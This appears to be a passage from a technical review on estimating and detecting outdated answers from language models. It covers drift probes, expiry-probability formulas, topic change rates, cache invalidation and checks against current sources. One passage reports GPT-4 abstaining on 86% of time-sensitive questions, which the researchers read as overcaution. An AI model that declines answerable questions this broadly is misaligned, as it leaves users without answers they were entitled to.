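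Elbadry and colleagues also computed a direction without training a probe, by subtracting the average activations for unchanged facts from those for changed facts. On all six models, this direction pointed partly towards uncertainty, with cosines from 0.09 to 0.60, and partly away from correctness. They attribute the overlap to confounding features, such as one that responds to unfamiliar names. That explanation is reasonable and supports their claim that a trained probe can find a signal beyond uncertainty, but it does not support the stronger claim that changed facts and uncertainty are unrelated in these models.

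### Ranking answers and raising an alarm

The probe's labels come from April 2026, but its inputs come from models whose training ended between 2022 and 2024. Any reading taken from a fixed model stays the same over time for a given question, so the probe's score for "Who governs Pennsylvania?" is the same the day before a governor leaves and the day after. The score can have an AUROC of 0.92 for ranking changed facts above unchanged ones across many questions on one date, but its AUROC for ranking the days after a change above the days before it on a single question is 0.5, no better than chance.

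Suppose an operator monitors 200 posts. A probe gives 100 high-turnover posts a score of 0.6 and the other 100 a score of 0.1. Its labels date from two years after the model's cutoff, by which time 60 posts in the first group and 10 in the second had changed hands. On that date the scores are perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the operator had used the same probe from the first day after the cutoff and flagged every score above 0.5:

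| Time since the cutoff | Posts flagged | Flagged answers that are stale | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 100 | 0 | 0.35 |
| One year | 100 | 30 | 0.35 |
| Two years | 100 | 60 | 0.35 |

The flags become more accurate over time because the world changes, while the scores stay the same. Putting a later year in the questions may raise the scores, but it will do so whether or not an office has a new holder.

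The score is therefore an estimate of *staleness risk*. It can still draw on much that the model learned before its cutoff. For example, Pennsylvania's governors can serve only two terms in a row, and Wolf was near the end of his second when Llama-2's training data ended in September 2022. News reports from that summer covered the race to succeed him, so the training text probably made clear that he would leave in January. For most positions the clues are weaker, such as how often a club changes coaches or how long a prime minister has been in office.

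Two findings fit this reading. The probes that Fierro and colleagues trained to recognise mutable facts also worked on kinds of fact absent from the probes' training data. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each post's holders appear near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a large public text collection they used as a proxy for the models' training data. The drift probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. More text about past successions would give a model more information for predicting future ones.

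The probe's average score also starts to rise for posts that got a new holder shortly before the cutoff, even though those count as unchanged. The probe may therefore be partly detecting that the model has seen little text about a post's latest holder.

The study does not test the probe on changes that happened after its training labels end, which is how an operator would use it. The training and test sets contain different facts, but both cover the same period. The probe could have learned patterns specific to that period, such as which countries held elections in 2024, and those patterns would also help on the test facts. Training on changes up to April 2025 and testing on those of the following year would show how much of the 0.80 to 0.93 performance carries over to later changes.

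### Two models, two probes and two sets of labels

A result from Elbadry and colleagues seems to count against this reading. They gave two models identical prompts about posts that changed hands between the models' training cutoffs. For example, the governorship of Pennsylvania changed in January 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff but before Mistral's, so only Mistral could have learned of the new governor from its training text. If a drift probe responds to what each model has learned, it should give Llama-2 the higher score.

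In the seven model pairs without Llama-2, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.995. Pairs with Llama-2 gave similar figures. The paper's first version concluded that this result rules out every explanation based on the question itself, because both models received the same question.

Each model has its own probe, trained on its own labels. Suppose two probes were trained on the same model, one with labels that assume a cutoff of September 2022 and the other with labels that assume September 2023. The first probe's labels would mark the Pennsylvania governorship as changed since the cutoff, and the second's would mark it as unchanged. Given the same prompt again, the first probe would very likely give it the higher score, even though the model is the same. The comparison between real models changes both the labels and the model, so it can't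 show which is responsible for the difference in scores.

This matters more because the comparison probably included facts that at least one probe had seen in training. One pair of models has 985 matched questions, but a fifth of the dataset is only about 700, so some of the 985 must come from outside the held-out fifth. Unless the researchers trained extra probes that excluded those facts, the probes had already seen their labels. The near-perfect separation also suggests this, since it is better than any result the probes achieved on held-out facts.

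Even on unseen facts, two probes trained with different labels could learn different general patterns, for instance that posts with an election in late 2022 are risky under one cutoff and safe under the other. Training two probes on a single model, each with its own set of labels, would measure this effect directly. If the scores separated much less than they do between models, that would be good evidence for Elbadry and colleagues' reading. Their result is compatible with a signal specific to each model, but we don't yet know whether such a signal exists.

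### Related tests and larger models

No one appears to have independently replicated the drift probe yet. The nearest independent test is in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), and its probe performed poorly.

Hossain and colleagues used Wikidata to build a dataset of 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, coaches and chairs. They looked for cases in which a model prefers the old name when the question has no date but the new name when it includes one. These cases made up 4% to 10% of the facts for which a model could produce the new name. Adding a date to the front of the question made the model give the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases.

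They then trained a linear probe to recognise such cases from the plain question, with no office or organisation shared between training and test data. Its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66 across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. At the threshold they chose, the probe caught 3% to 23% of the cases.

The drift probe looks for facts that changed after the cutoff, while this one looks for newer facts that a model has learned but doesn't use, so this result is not a failed replication. The models here were also base models without instruction tuning, and the test set had only 32 to 87 positive cases per model. Every record in this dataset is about a position whose holder changed, so a probe gains nothing from telling changeable facts from permanent ones. The comparison suggests that a drift probe might also lose some of its advantage on equally uniform data, although its scores within single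 kinds of fact suggest that it would keep much of it.

The largest model in either study has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and Elbadry and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.828 and their 9-billion-parameter one scored 0.801, so there is no sign in that pair that the signal grows with model size.

Larger models also give outdated answers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that eight major models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, performed much worse on medical questions that needed up-to-date verdicts. A larger model would also get more of the unchanged facts right, which would remove much of the dilution that lowered the AUROCs of the confidence measures. Entropy might then perform better than it does in small models, or it might perform worse because large models assign very high probability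 to their old answers. Testing the drift probe on large models requires access to their activations, which for closed models is generally limited to the companies that own them.

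## Estimating how likely an answer is to have expired

An operator can roughly estimate how likely an answer is to be outdated from the question's topic and the time since the training cutoff, without looking inside the model. Topic matters because some facts change every few weeks and others almost never do.

The *topic change rate* is how many times a year, on average, the correct answer to a question on a topic changes. If 50 ministries change minister 200 times in ten years, the rate is 200/500, or 0.4 a year per ministry. A query surge is a rise in how often people ask, and it can happen at any change rate. The Copernicus meme caused a surge in questions on a topic whose answers hardly ever change, while the new dose on zolpidem's label caused almost no surge.

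### From a rate to a probability

Let λ be a topic's change rate and t the number of years since the training cutoff. Divide t into n short intervals and suppose that the chance of a change in each one is λt/n, whatever happened in the others. The chance of no change at all is then (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. The probability of at least one change is therefore

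P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

| Topic | Changes a year | After six months | After one year | After two years | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 0.02 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 12% | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| Volatile | 2 | 63% | 86% | 98% | Over 99% |

The formula also gives the time an answer takes to reach a chosen risk. An operator who wants to check answers once their risk of having expired passes 10% can wait −ln(0.9)/λ years, which is more than five years for the stable topic, five months for the moderate one and 19 days for the volatile one.

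All of this depends on a constant rate, meaning that an answer that became correct last week is as likely to change tomorrow as one that has stood for ten years. The formula also counts changes rather than wrong answers, so it slightly overstates the risk when an old answer becomes right again, as when a club rehires a former coach.

A topic's average rate can also overstate how many answers have changed when some questions change more often than others. Suppose half the questions in the moderate topic never change and the other half change 0.5 times a year. The average is still 0.25, but after five years only 46% of the answers have changed, compared with the 71% in the table. Using narrower topics reduces this error but leaves fewer past changes from which to estimate each topic's rate.

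### The expected share of expired answers in live traffic

To get a figure for a whole service, multiply each topic's probability by its share of the queries and add up the results:

S(t) = Σ wₖ(1 − e^(−λₖt)),

where wₖ is the share of queries on topic k and λₖ is that topic's change rate. The following example is illustrative, with invented shares and rates, and takes t as one year.

| Topic | Chance of a change | Share of queries | Adds to total | Share after a shift | Adds to total |
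| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable (0.02 a year) | 2.0% | 70% | 1.4% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Moderate (0.25 a year) | 22.1% | 25% | 5.5% | 25% | 5.5% |
| Volatile (2 a year) | 86.5% | 5% | 4.3% | 15% | 13.0% |
| Total | | 100% | about 11% | 100% | about 20% |

About 11% of the queries now have a different correct answer from the one they had at the cutoff. If volatile questions replace some of the stable ones and grow from 5% to 15% of traffic, the figure rises to about 20%, even though no more facts have changed and the model is the same. Not all of these queries get stale answers, because the model was already wrong about some of them at the cutoff. If it was right 90% of the time on every topic then, stale answers make up about 10% of its output when volatile questions are 5% of traffic.

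Unlike average confidence, this signal rises as the model gets older, because the calculation uses a clock and rates from outside the model. With the original mix of queries, it rises by about 0.6 percentage points a month. But it rises by the same 0.02 points on the day a new pope takes office as on the day before.

A surge in queries can even lower the operator's estimate when it should rise. Suppose the pope changes an average of 0.1 times a year. One year after the cutoff, the model's answer to a question about the pope has a 9.5% chance of having expired, below the service's average of 11%. If a pope dies and people ask about the papacy more often, those questions pull the average down slightly, just as the model's answers to them become wrong.

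An operator could still test the estimate by checking the answers to 400 randomly chosen queries against current sources and counting how many have changed since the cutoff. If the true share is 11%, the share in the sample will usually be within about three percentage points of it, which is precise enough to tell 11% from 20%.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced the idea of discounting a model's answers by their expected lifetime. Zhang and Choi used 322 questions that people had typed into a search engine, with the correct answers as of 2018 and 2021. The answers to 157 of them changed between those years.

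T5, a Google language model that answered from memory, got 36.0% of the questions right when graded against the 2018 answers and 17.4% when graded against the 2021 answers. The accuracy of DPR, a system that looked for answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, fell from 37.9% to 17.1%.

A separate calibration model for each system estimated the probability that an answer was correct. Zhang and Choi set a confidence threshold so that answers above it were 55% accurate in 2018. Measured against the 2021 answers, accuracy above the same threshold was 27.2% for T5 and 22.4% for DPR. An operator who had promised users 55% accuracy would not have learned of the drop from the confidence scores.

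To correct for this, Zhang and Choi trained a small language model, BERT, to predict how long a fact lasts. They turned each question and answer into a statement, added "lasting" and two blanks, and had the model fill the blanks with one of 13 durations. They trained it on about 11,700 dated facts from Wikidata. They report that models trained without any durations from the dataset the test questions came from were within three years of the true duration for 65% of facts. A baseline that always guessed the average was that close for 11%.

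They then reduced the confidence in each answer according to its predicted duration:

c_m = c(q, a) × Σ P(d|q, a), summed over every duration d ≥ m.

Here c(q, a) is the original confidence in answer a to question q, m is the time since the model's training date, and P(d|q, a) is the predicted probability that the fact lasts for time d. Suppose the original confidence is 0.8 and three years have passed. If the model gives the fact a 30% chance of lasting one year, 20% of lasting two and 50% of lasting five, the new confidence is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a constant change rate, the sum would be e^(−λm), so the discount is one minus the staleness risk.

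The table gives the results on the 2021 answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten equal-sized groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

| Adjustment | T5: calibration error | T5: accuracy above threshold | DPR: calibration error | DPR: accuracy above threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.265 | 27.2% | 0.433 | 22.4% |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 30.5% | 0.259 | 25.6% |
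| Discount by predicted duration | 0.131 | 29.3% | 0.235 | 43.5% |
| Zero confidence in answers known to have changed | 0.116 | 47.8% | 0.172 | 38.7% |

The discount halved T5's calibration error, from 0.265 to 0.131. Nearly two-thirds of that improvement came from lowering confidence in general, since the same reduction for every answer cut the error to 0.180. At the threshold meant to give 55% accuracy, the discount raised T5's accuracy only from 27.2% to 29.3%, slightly less than the uniform reduction did. T5's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones barely changed (0.766 before and 0.765 after). So for T5, the discount was good at correcting overall confidence but did little to identify expired answers.

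DPR did much better at the threshold, reaching 43.5%. That is higher than the 38.7% it reached when the researchers set its confidence to zero on every answer they knew had changed. Forecasting which answers have changed shouldn't work better than knowing, so the 43.5% may depend on a small number of answers above the threshold.

Predicted durations also helped decide when to search. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer from memory unless the estimated chance that a fact had changed was at least 50%, in which case DPR searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. This method searched for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% of all questions right, compared with 19.6% when searching every time. Both models are weak by today's standards, and the test covers a single three-year gap, so these figures are better evidence that the approach can work than of how much it would help now.

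By contrast, GPT-4 abstained on 86% of the same questions, with a prompt that gave its cutoff as September 2021 and the date as May 2023. It abstained on 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. About 53% of the questions it abstained on had changed answers, compared with 49% of all the questions, so its abstentions barely indicated which answers had changed.

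Zhang and Choi conclude that GPT-4 overestimated how often it needed to abstain. This is likely, but their test isn't conclusive. They counted any reply that mentioned the cutoff or real-time information as an abstention, so they may have included replies that gave an answer with a warning. They also sorted the questions by how the answers had changed before GPT-4's cutoff, but it is changes after the cutoff that would make GPT-4's answers stale.

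### Counting past changes

For facts with a dated history, nobody needs to train a model to predict durations. Alongside their drift probe, Elbadry and colleagues tested a baseline that only counts how often a post had changed hands before the model's cutoff. They divided the number of changes by the number of years on record to get an annual rate ρ and gave each question the score

s = 1 − e^(−ρ(t_q − τ)),

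where τ is the cutoff and t_q is the year in the question. This is the expiry formula with a separate rate for each post.

The baseline, a simple count of past changes with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.709 for identifying changed facts on the 92% of questions where the post had changed hands before the cutoff. None of the confidence, uncertainty and correctness measures in the same study averaged above 0.56. The baseline worked best for coaches (0.81) and heads of government (0.79) and worst for company owners (0.65).

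The comparison may understate how well past rates work. The score depends on the year in the question, even though that year doesn't affect whether a fact counts as changed. For the same post, a question about 2024 gets a lower score than one about 2026, and that difference adds noise to the ranking.

On the other 8% of questions, the post had no recorded change before the cutoff, so the rate is zero and every question gets a score of zero. A company that still has its first chair therefore gets the same score as one whose chair can never change. The AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.5.

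In the simulation that checked a fifth of the questions, this baseline caught 49% of the stale facts. It caught 52% where the post had changed before and 20% where it hadn't, because it chose which of those questions to check at random.

An operator can partly correct for the problem of first-ever changes by using the average rate of change for similar posts. Suppose coaches change 0.4 times a year on average, and the operator gives that average the weight of five years of observation, or two changes in five years. A club that has had one coach in its three years on record then gets a rate of (0 + 2)/(3 + 5) = 0.25 changes a year instead of zero. After ten years with no change, the rate would be 2/15, or 0.13. This works only if the operator puts the post in a sensible group. In a field where rules have never changed, the average is also zero, so the method wouldn't help predict the first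 change.

### Measuring rates from web pages and databases

Many topics have no dated list of past answers. Engineers who store web answers for reuse face a similar problem, since they must decide how long each answer stays valid. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimated this from repeated snapshots of the pages behind the answers.

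They sorted 8,072 questions into five classes by how quickly the answers were likely to change. For each question, they ran a web search, saved the top pages, and fetched them again after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. A page counted as changed if its main text differed at all from the first copy. For each class, they then chose the half-life h, the time after which half the pages have changed, that best fitted the observed changes. This corresponds to a change rate of ln 2/h.

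The calculation is simple when each page is revisited only once. If 20 of 100 pages have changed after seven days, then 1 − e^(−7λ) = 0.2, so λ is −ln(0.8)/7, or 0.032 a day, and the half-life is about 22 days. Dividing 20 changes by 700 page-days would give a slightly lower rate, because a page that changed twice between visits would count only once.

| Class of question | Fitted half-life |
| --- | --- |
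| Timeless (history, definitions) | 22 days |
| Slow (company facts, policies) | 16 days |
| Medium (news, finance) | 15 hours |
| Fast (live scores, prices) | 3 hours |

For the fifth class, which includes traffic and weather, Mansoor and colleagues assumed a half-life of 30 seconds. Their system reuses a stored answer only if its estimated risk is at most 10%. After a safety factor for answers, this limit allows reuse for about two days for timeless questions and 18 minutes for fast-changing ones.

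These are half-lives of pages, and pages change much more often than facts. A half-life of 22 days is equivalent to 11.5 changes a year, which is far too many for historical facts. A language model judged 396 of the page changes and found that only 34.3% would make a stored answer wrong. Multiplying 11.5 by 0.343 still gives almost four new answers a year for a timeless question. The 34.3% is an average over all the classes, and the share for timeless questions must be far lower. Estimating topic change rates from page snapshots therefore requires measuring, for each topic, how often a page change alters the answer.

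Snapshots can also miss the fastest changes. Live scoreboards often blocked automated visits, which made fast-changing pages look more stable than medium-speed ones in an early fit. The week-long follow-up correctly showed the fast-changing pages as less stable.

A stored page has an address and a save time, so the formula can count from a known date and a program can fetch the page again. A model's answer comes from many passages written at different times, and nobody can refresh it separately from the rest of the model. The official cutoff is also only a rough starting date, because models have less information about the months just before it. If a model's latest information on a moderate topic is a year older than its cutoff, the risk one year after the cutoff is 39%, rather than the 22% the formula gives when counting from the cutoff.

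Edits to a database also don't always reflect changes in the world. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, looked at 27 changes that editors made to the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's Wikidata entry in 2018. Only two reflected something new in the world, such as his move to Juventus. Ten added older facts, and fifteen were corrections, such as changing his height from 185 to 185.4 cm.

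The researchers then examined a sample of 200 edits made in 2020 to the entries of Premier League footballers. About 9% reflected real changes, so counting all edits would have overstated the rate of change about elevenfold. They also found that the number of past edits did not help predict which kinds of fact were stable. The dates on which facts began and ended, as in the timelines that Elbadry and colleagues used, are a much better basis for estimating the rate, though the estimate is too low if a timeline omits an office-holder.

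### When the rate is not constant

The best evidence against a constant rate comes from Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, which fits lifetimes to facts from 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. Karhade uses the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter κ:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/τ)^κ).

Here t is the time since the fact became true, and τ sets the time scale. When κ = 1, the formula reduces to the constant-rate formula with λ = 1/τ. When κ is below 1, a fact becomes less likely to change the longer it has lasted. Karhade found κ below 1 in every group of Wikipedia facts and in nine of the ten groups from the patient records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors replace on a schedule.

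With τ = 4 years and κ = 0.5, a fact that became true just before the cutoff has a 39% chance of changing in the following year, while one that had already lasted nine years has an 8% chance. A constant rate of 0.25 per year gives 22% for both.

Some of this pattern may come from mixing facts that change at different rates. In the earlier example, half the answers in a topic never change and half change 0.5 times a year. Each answer's rate is constant, but the average rate among answers that have survived for five years is only 0.04 changes a year, because most of the changeable ones have already changed. In either case, an estimate should take account of how long an answer had already been true at the cutoff.

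Zhang and Choi's system doesn't do this, and they give an example of the resulting error. One question asks when a volcano last erupted in Iceland. In 2018 the recorded answer was 2010, and in 2021 it was March 2021. The system made a reasonable prediction that the answer would last ten years, but it compared those ten years with the three since training. If it had counted from 2010, the ten years would have ended in 2020.

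The formula is more inaccurate for scheduled changes. Suppose a governor must leave office two years after a model's cutoff, at the end of a four-year term. A rate of 0.25 per year gives a 22% risk after one year, when the true risk is close to zero, and 39% just after the handover, when the answer is certainly wrong. The operator can correct most of this error with a calendar of scheduled changes. For an election that an incumbent might win, the operator can enter the date of the result and a probability of defeat.

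Not every change can be dated in advance. Pletenev and colleagues found several kinds of outdated answers in older question-answering benchmarks. The next host of the Winter Olympics changed from Beijing to Milan on a known schedule. The attorney general for England and Wales changed at less regular intervals, and few people would have predicted that South Africa would replace Nigeria as Africa's largest economy.

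Elections also change many answers at once. A change of government replaces every minister in a day, so the traffic-level estimate can be right on average over many years and still be far off in any one year. More queries don't reduce this error when they all concern the same cabinet.

In some fields, the rate of change rises over time. Zhang and Choi give the example of the world's tallest building, a record they expect to change more often as technology advances. If a topic starts at 0.25 changes a year and the rate doubles every year, the chance of a change within two years is 66%, compared with 39% at a constant 0.25. Rates can also drop to zero. Their system predicted that the number of episodes of the television series *Touching Evil* would change after a year, but the series had ended.

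### Putting questions under the wrong topic

The signal also depends on sorting each query into the right topic. The classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained to separate changeable questions from permanent ones had an average F1 score of 0.906 across seven languages, higher than that of any general language model they tested. It misclassified permanent questions as changeable twice as often as the reverse. For example, it classified the area of Liechtenstein as changeable, but "What is the most popular social network in the world?" and "How many works has Stephen King written?" as permanent.

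Small errors in assigning questions to topics matter because stable questions make up most of the traffic. In the illustrative service, putting a tenth of the stable questions under the volatile topic raises the estimated share of expired answers from 11% to 17%. Putting all the volatile questions under the stable topic lowers the estimate to 7%.

Avoiding some errors requires information that the question doesn't contain. Pletenev and colleagues point out that the answers to most questions about a person stop changing when the person dies, so classifying a question about Stephen King correctly can depend on whether he is alive. The classifier's information about that can also go out of date.

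### Systems that use part of the signal

A search of research preprints from June 2025 onwards found no monitor, deployed or proposed, that weights live traffic by how quickly each topic changes. Companies may run one they haven't published. Several systems have some of the parts of such a monitor.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, give traffic shares and update rates. In their representative workload, code generation and API documentation make up 60% of queries and change by 0.01% a day. Financial data make up 10%, and stock prices change by 80% an hour. They use the update rates to decide how long to keep stored answers, from minutes for stock prices to a week for code.

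With their numbers in the traffic formula, code and documentation would add about 2 percentage points to the expired share a year after the cutoff. Financial data would add 10 points within hours of the cutoff and no more after that. A topic whose answers expire that quickly only hides slower changes in other topics, so an operator would do better to send its questions to a live source and leave them out of the estimate.

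*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks topic shares. It groups queries into clusters, compares each batch with the previous one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of distance between two distributions), and regroups the queries when the divergence exceeds 0.05. It scores each cluster's quality from user feedback rather than from a change rate. The divergence alone would be a poor substitute for change rates. In the illustrative service, the shift that raises the expired share from 11% to 20% has a divergence of only about 0.02, which is below the threshold.

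When deciding whether to search the web, GPT-4o already behaved as if it took into account how quickly each question's answer changes. Pletenev and colleagues asked it 400 questions through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Its decision to search had a correlation of at least 0.66 with whether the answer could change over time, but at most 0.36 with any uncertainty measure they tried. OpenAI hasn't explained how the model decided, so it may have learned this behavior or followed a rule the company wrote.

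The closest large deployment filters articles rather than a model's answers. Bai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems*, describe two filters in Google Discover, a news and articles feed with hundreds of millions of daily users. One predicts from an item's content how quickly it will get its visits, and removes it once it should have had most of them. It removes a guide to tonight's meteor shower after about a day, whether or not anyone has published a newer one. The other compares each item with later ones on the same subject and removes it when a later one makes it out of date. For example, the news of Queen Elizabeth II's death made reports that she was under medical supervision out of date.

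Over two years with both filters, user complaints about stale items fell by 54.9% compared with the period before the filters. Complaints about items that had gone stale with age fell by 34.4%, and complaints about items that newer reports had overtaken fell by 64.0%. Other changes to the feed may have contributed to these drops. The forecasting filter needs only the item and the current time, but the other filter can't work until someone publishes a newer report.

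## Evidence that a particular fact has changed

Operators of language models can also use newer reports to find out what is out of date, as Google Discover's second filter does. Such reports are one form of *change evidence*, which is information from outside the model that a particular fact has changed. A monitor that receives this evidence can give a different reading on the day the fact changes, unlike one that sees only the queries and a fixed model.

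The reading's delay depends on how long somebody takes to record the change and how long the operator's system takes to pick up the record and link it to the questions it affects.

### Change notices from sources

An operator can follow a source such as Wikidata's edit log, an official journal or a medical society's guidelines, and match each edit to the questions users ask. An edit that gives Francis's papacy an end date clearly affects "Who is the Pope?" When a medical society revises a guideline, a person or a program has to work out which questions have new answers, and that matching takes most of the effort.

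A notice can also arrive before the change takes effect, so the system has to store each change's effective date. An operator who acted on the EU's lead directive as soon as it came out would have replaced a correct answer two years too soon. The system also has to filter out edits that don't reflect a change in the world, which were the great majority in Shrinivasan and Razniewski's Wikidata sample.

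*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares edit notices with alarms raised from observed failures, in systems that work out an answer in several steps, store the result and reuse it. The researchers edited facts in a knowledge base behind 300 types of question, replayed streams of 200,000 queries on five open-weight models, and checked a random 10% of the answers against the current knowledge base. One version of the system deleted a stored result whenever it was notified of a relevant edit. Another did the same and also had a detector that retired results after too many failed checks.

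| Edits announced | Stale answers per 10,000 queries, notices only | Notices and failure detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

The system with both edit notices and the failure detector served no stale answers when every edit was announced. But when a fifth of the notices were missing, notices alone let through 125 stale answers, almost twice as many as the failure detector alone (66).

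The detector keeps a score for each stored result. The score rises with each failed check and falls with each passed one, but never below zero, and the system retires the result when the score reaches a threshold. The weights given to failures and passes can determine whether the detector catches a change that affects only some of the questions a result answers. Suppose such a change raises the result's failure rate from 5% to 25%. With +7 for a failure and −1 for a pass, the score moves by an average of 0.05 × 7 − 0.95 = −0.6 per check before the change and 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 = +1 after it, so it soon reaches the threshold. With +1 and −1, it moves by −0.9 before and −0.5 after, so it still tends to fall when the result is out of date. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, two counting rules from existing systems left about half of 156 outdated results in use at the end of the stream, while a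 weighted detector left 2%.

Both methods had advantages that a live service would lack. Each notice in this experiment was by definition an edit that changed the answer to a question, so there were no corrections to filter out and no matching errors. The failure detector relied on labels for one answer in ten, taken from an up-to-date knowledge base.

Deleting too much can also reduce accuracy. On a timeline of real Wikidata changes, only about 3% of the answers covered by a stored result changed in a typical year, and deleting the whole result at each notice lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) reports a more extreme case in programs that store fixes for failed server requests. When one rule changed and the program deleted everything it had stored about the same database table, its first-try success on the table's other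 rules fell to 0% for five of seven models.

*FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) describes a system that stores answers about companies' financial filings along with the version of every source document used. When a company amends a filing, the system uses an index to find and delete only the answers that relied on the old version. On 544 requests, it reused stored answers 53% of the time and served none that relied on an old version. Without the deletions, it reused just as many, but 126 outputs were out of date. These counts cover only the recorded sources, so an answer can pass the check and still be wrong.

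A model that answers from memory has no list of the documents behind each answer, so the operator has to match notices to questions by subject. Some sources don't publish notices at all. For those, *PACE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the wording of the question to decide how long to keep an answer. The researchers tested their system, which runs on a robot that sells cars, on scripted price changes. With no expiry rule, 86% of its answers to time-sensitive questions were stale. Expiry after an hour cut that to 55%, and expiry after 15 minutes cut it to 30%. Never storing such answers cut it to zero but made replies slower.

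### What happens when a notice is missing

A checker can do worse with an incomplete list of changes than with no list. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They asked language models to judge answers that cited the old standard. They gave each model the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any mention of the replacement removed. In some runs they also included a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the standards, they had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line listed the old document as still in force.

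| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. Presenting the line as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. Either change also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. An operator who gives a judge a list of known changes should therefore tell it that the list is incomplete, and accept some extra false alarms.

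### Comparing answers with a current source

An operator can sample recent answers, look up each question in a current source and compare what it finds with the model's answer, without waiting for a notice that a fact has changed. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, built a system that could do the lookups. It searches Wikipedia first and has GPT-4o-mini extract an answer. If Wikipedia doesn't cover the question, the system splits it into parts and searches the wider web.

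When annotators reviewed 105 of the results, they found that 89.5% accurately reflected the evidence the search had found. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be false, because stale answers are usually rare. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 answers, of which 950 are current and 50 are stale, and 10.5% of the lookups return a wrong answer. About 100 current answers and at most 50 stale ones will disagree with the lookup, so at least about two-thirds of the flags will be false. Repeating the lookup for flagged answers would remove most of the false flags if the errors were independent, but a second search often finds the same misleading page.

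Each check requires at least one search and one model call, so most services can check only a fraction of their traffic. Knowing how often facts on a topic change can help a service decide which answers to check first. The time it takes to detect an outdated answer depends on how often the sample includes the affected question and how soon the source is corrected.

The sources may be old. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines cases in which outdated documents override answers that a model would otherwise have got right. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect with BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes-or-no questions with background passages. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current answers 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the benchmark's original ones. With the passages, they matched the original answers 12.2 points more often than the current ones. A comparison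 that uses a language model to read the evidence should therefore give it the date of each page and prefer the most recent reliable page.

### Disagreement with a model that has a later cutoff

Another possible source of newer information is a model trained on later text. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a cheap way to use one. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the program records the probability that it assigns to each of the answer's T tokens. The score is

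exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p₂(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the question, yₜ is the answer's token number t, and p₂ is the second model's probability. The score is 1 if the second model was certain of every token, and rises as the answer becomes more surprising to it. The second model doesn't write an answer of its own, so the cost is a single pass through it.

Suppose a model names "Francis" as the pope in June 2025, and the name is a single token. A model trained on text that covers the conclave might give that token a probability of 0.02, for a score of 1/0.02 = 50. A model whose training ended in December 2024 might give it 0.98, for a score of 1.02, the same score it would have given in March, when the answer was correct. Adding ten more models from 2024 wouldn't help, because they would also give "Francis" a high probability.

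On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The second model didn't have to be more capable, because models of similar size from different families make different mistakes. But none of the benchmarks tested facts that had changed. Models from different companies learned facts such as who was pope from much the same news, so for detecting outdated answers, it matters more that the second model has a later training cutoff than a different design.

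Models also disagree for reasons unrelated to their cutoffs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google scored the same texts. The OpenAI and Mistral models both had a cutoff of October 2023, and their scores correlated at 0.62. Their average correlation with the Google model, whose cutoff was fifteen months later, was also 0.62. Scoring a text depends less on recent facts than naming an office-holder does, but the result is a reason not to treat every disagreement as a sign of newer knowledge. An operator could measure how much more often a pair of models disagrees on facts known to have changed between their cutoffs than on other facts.

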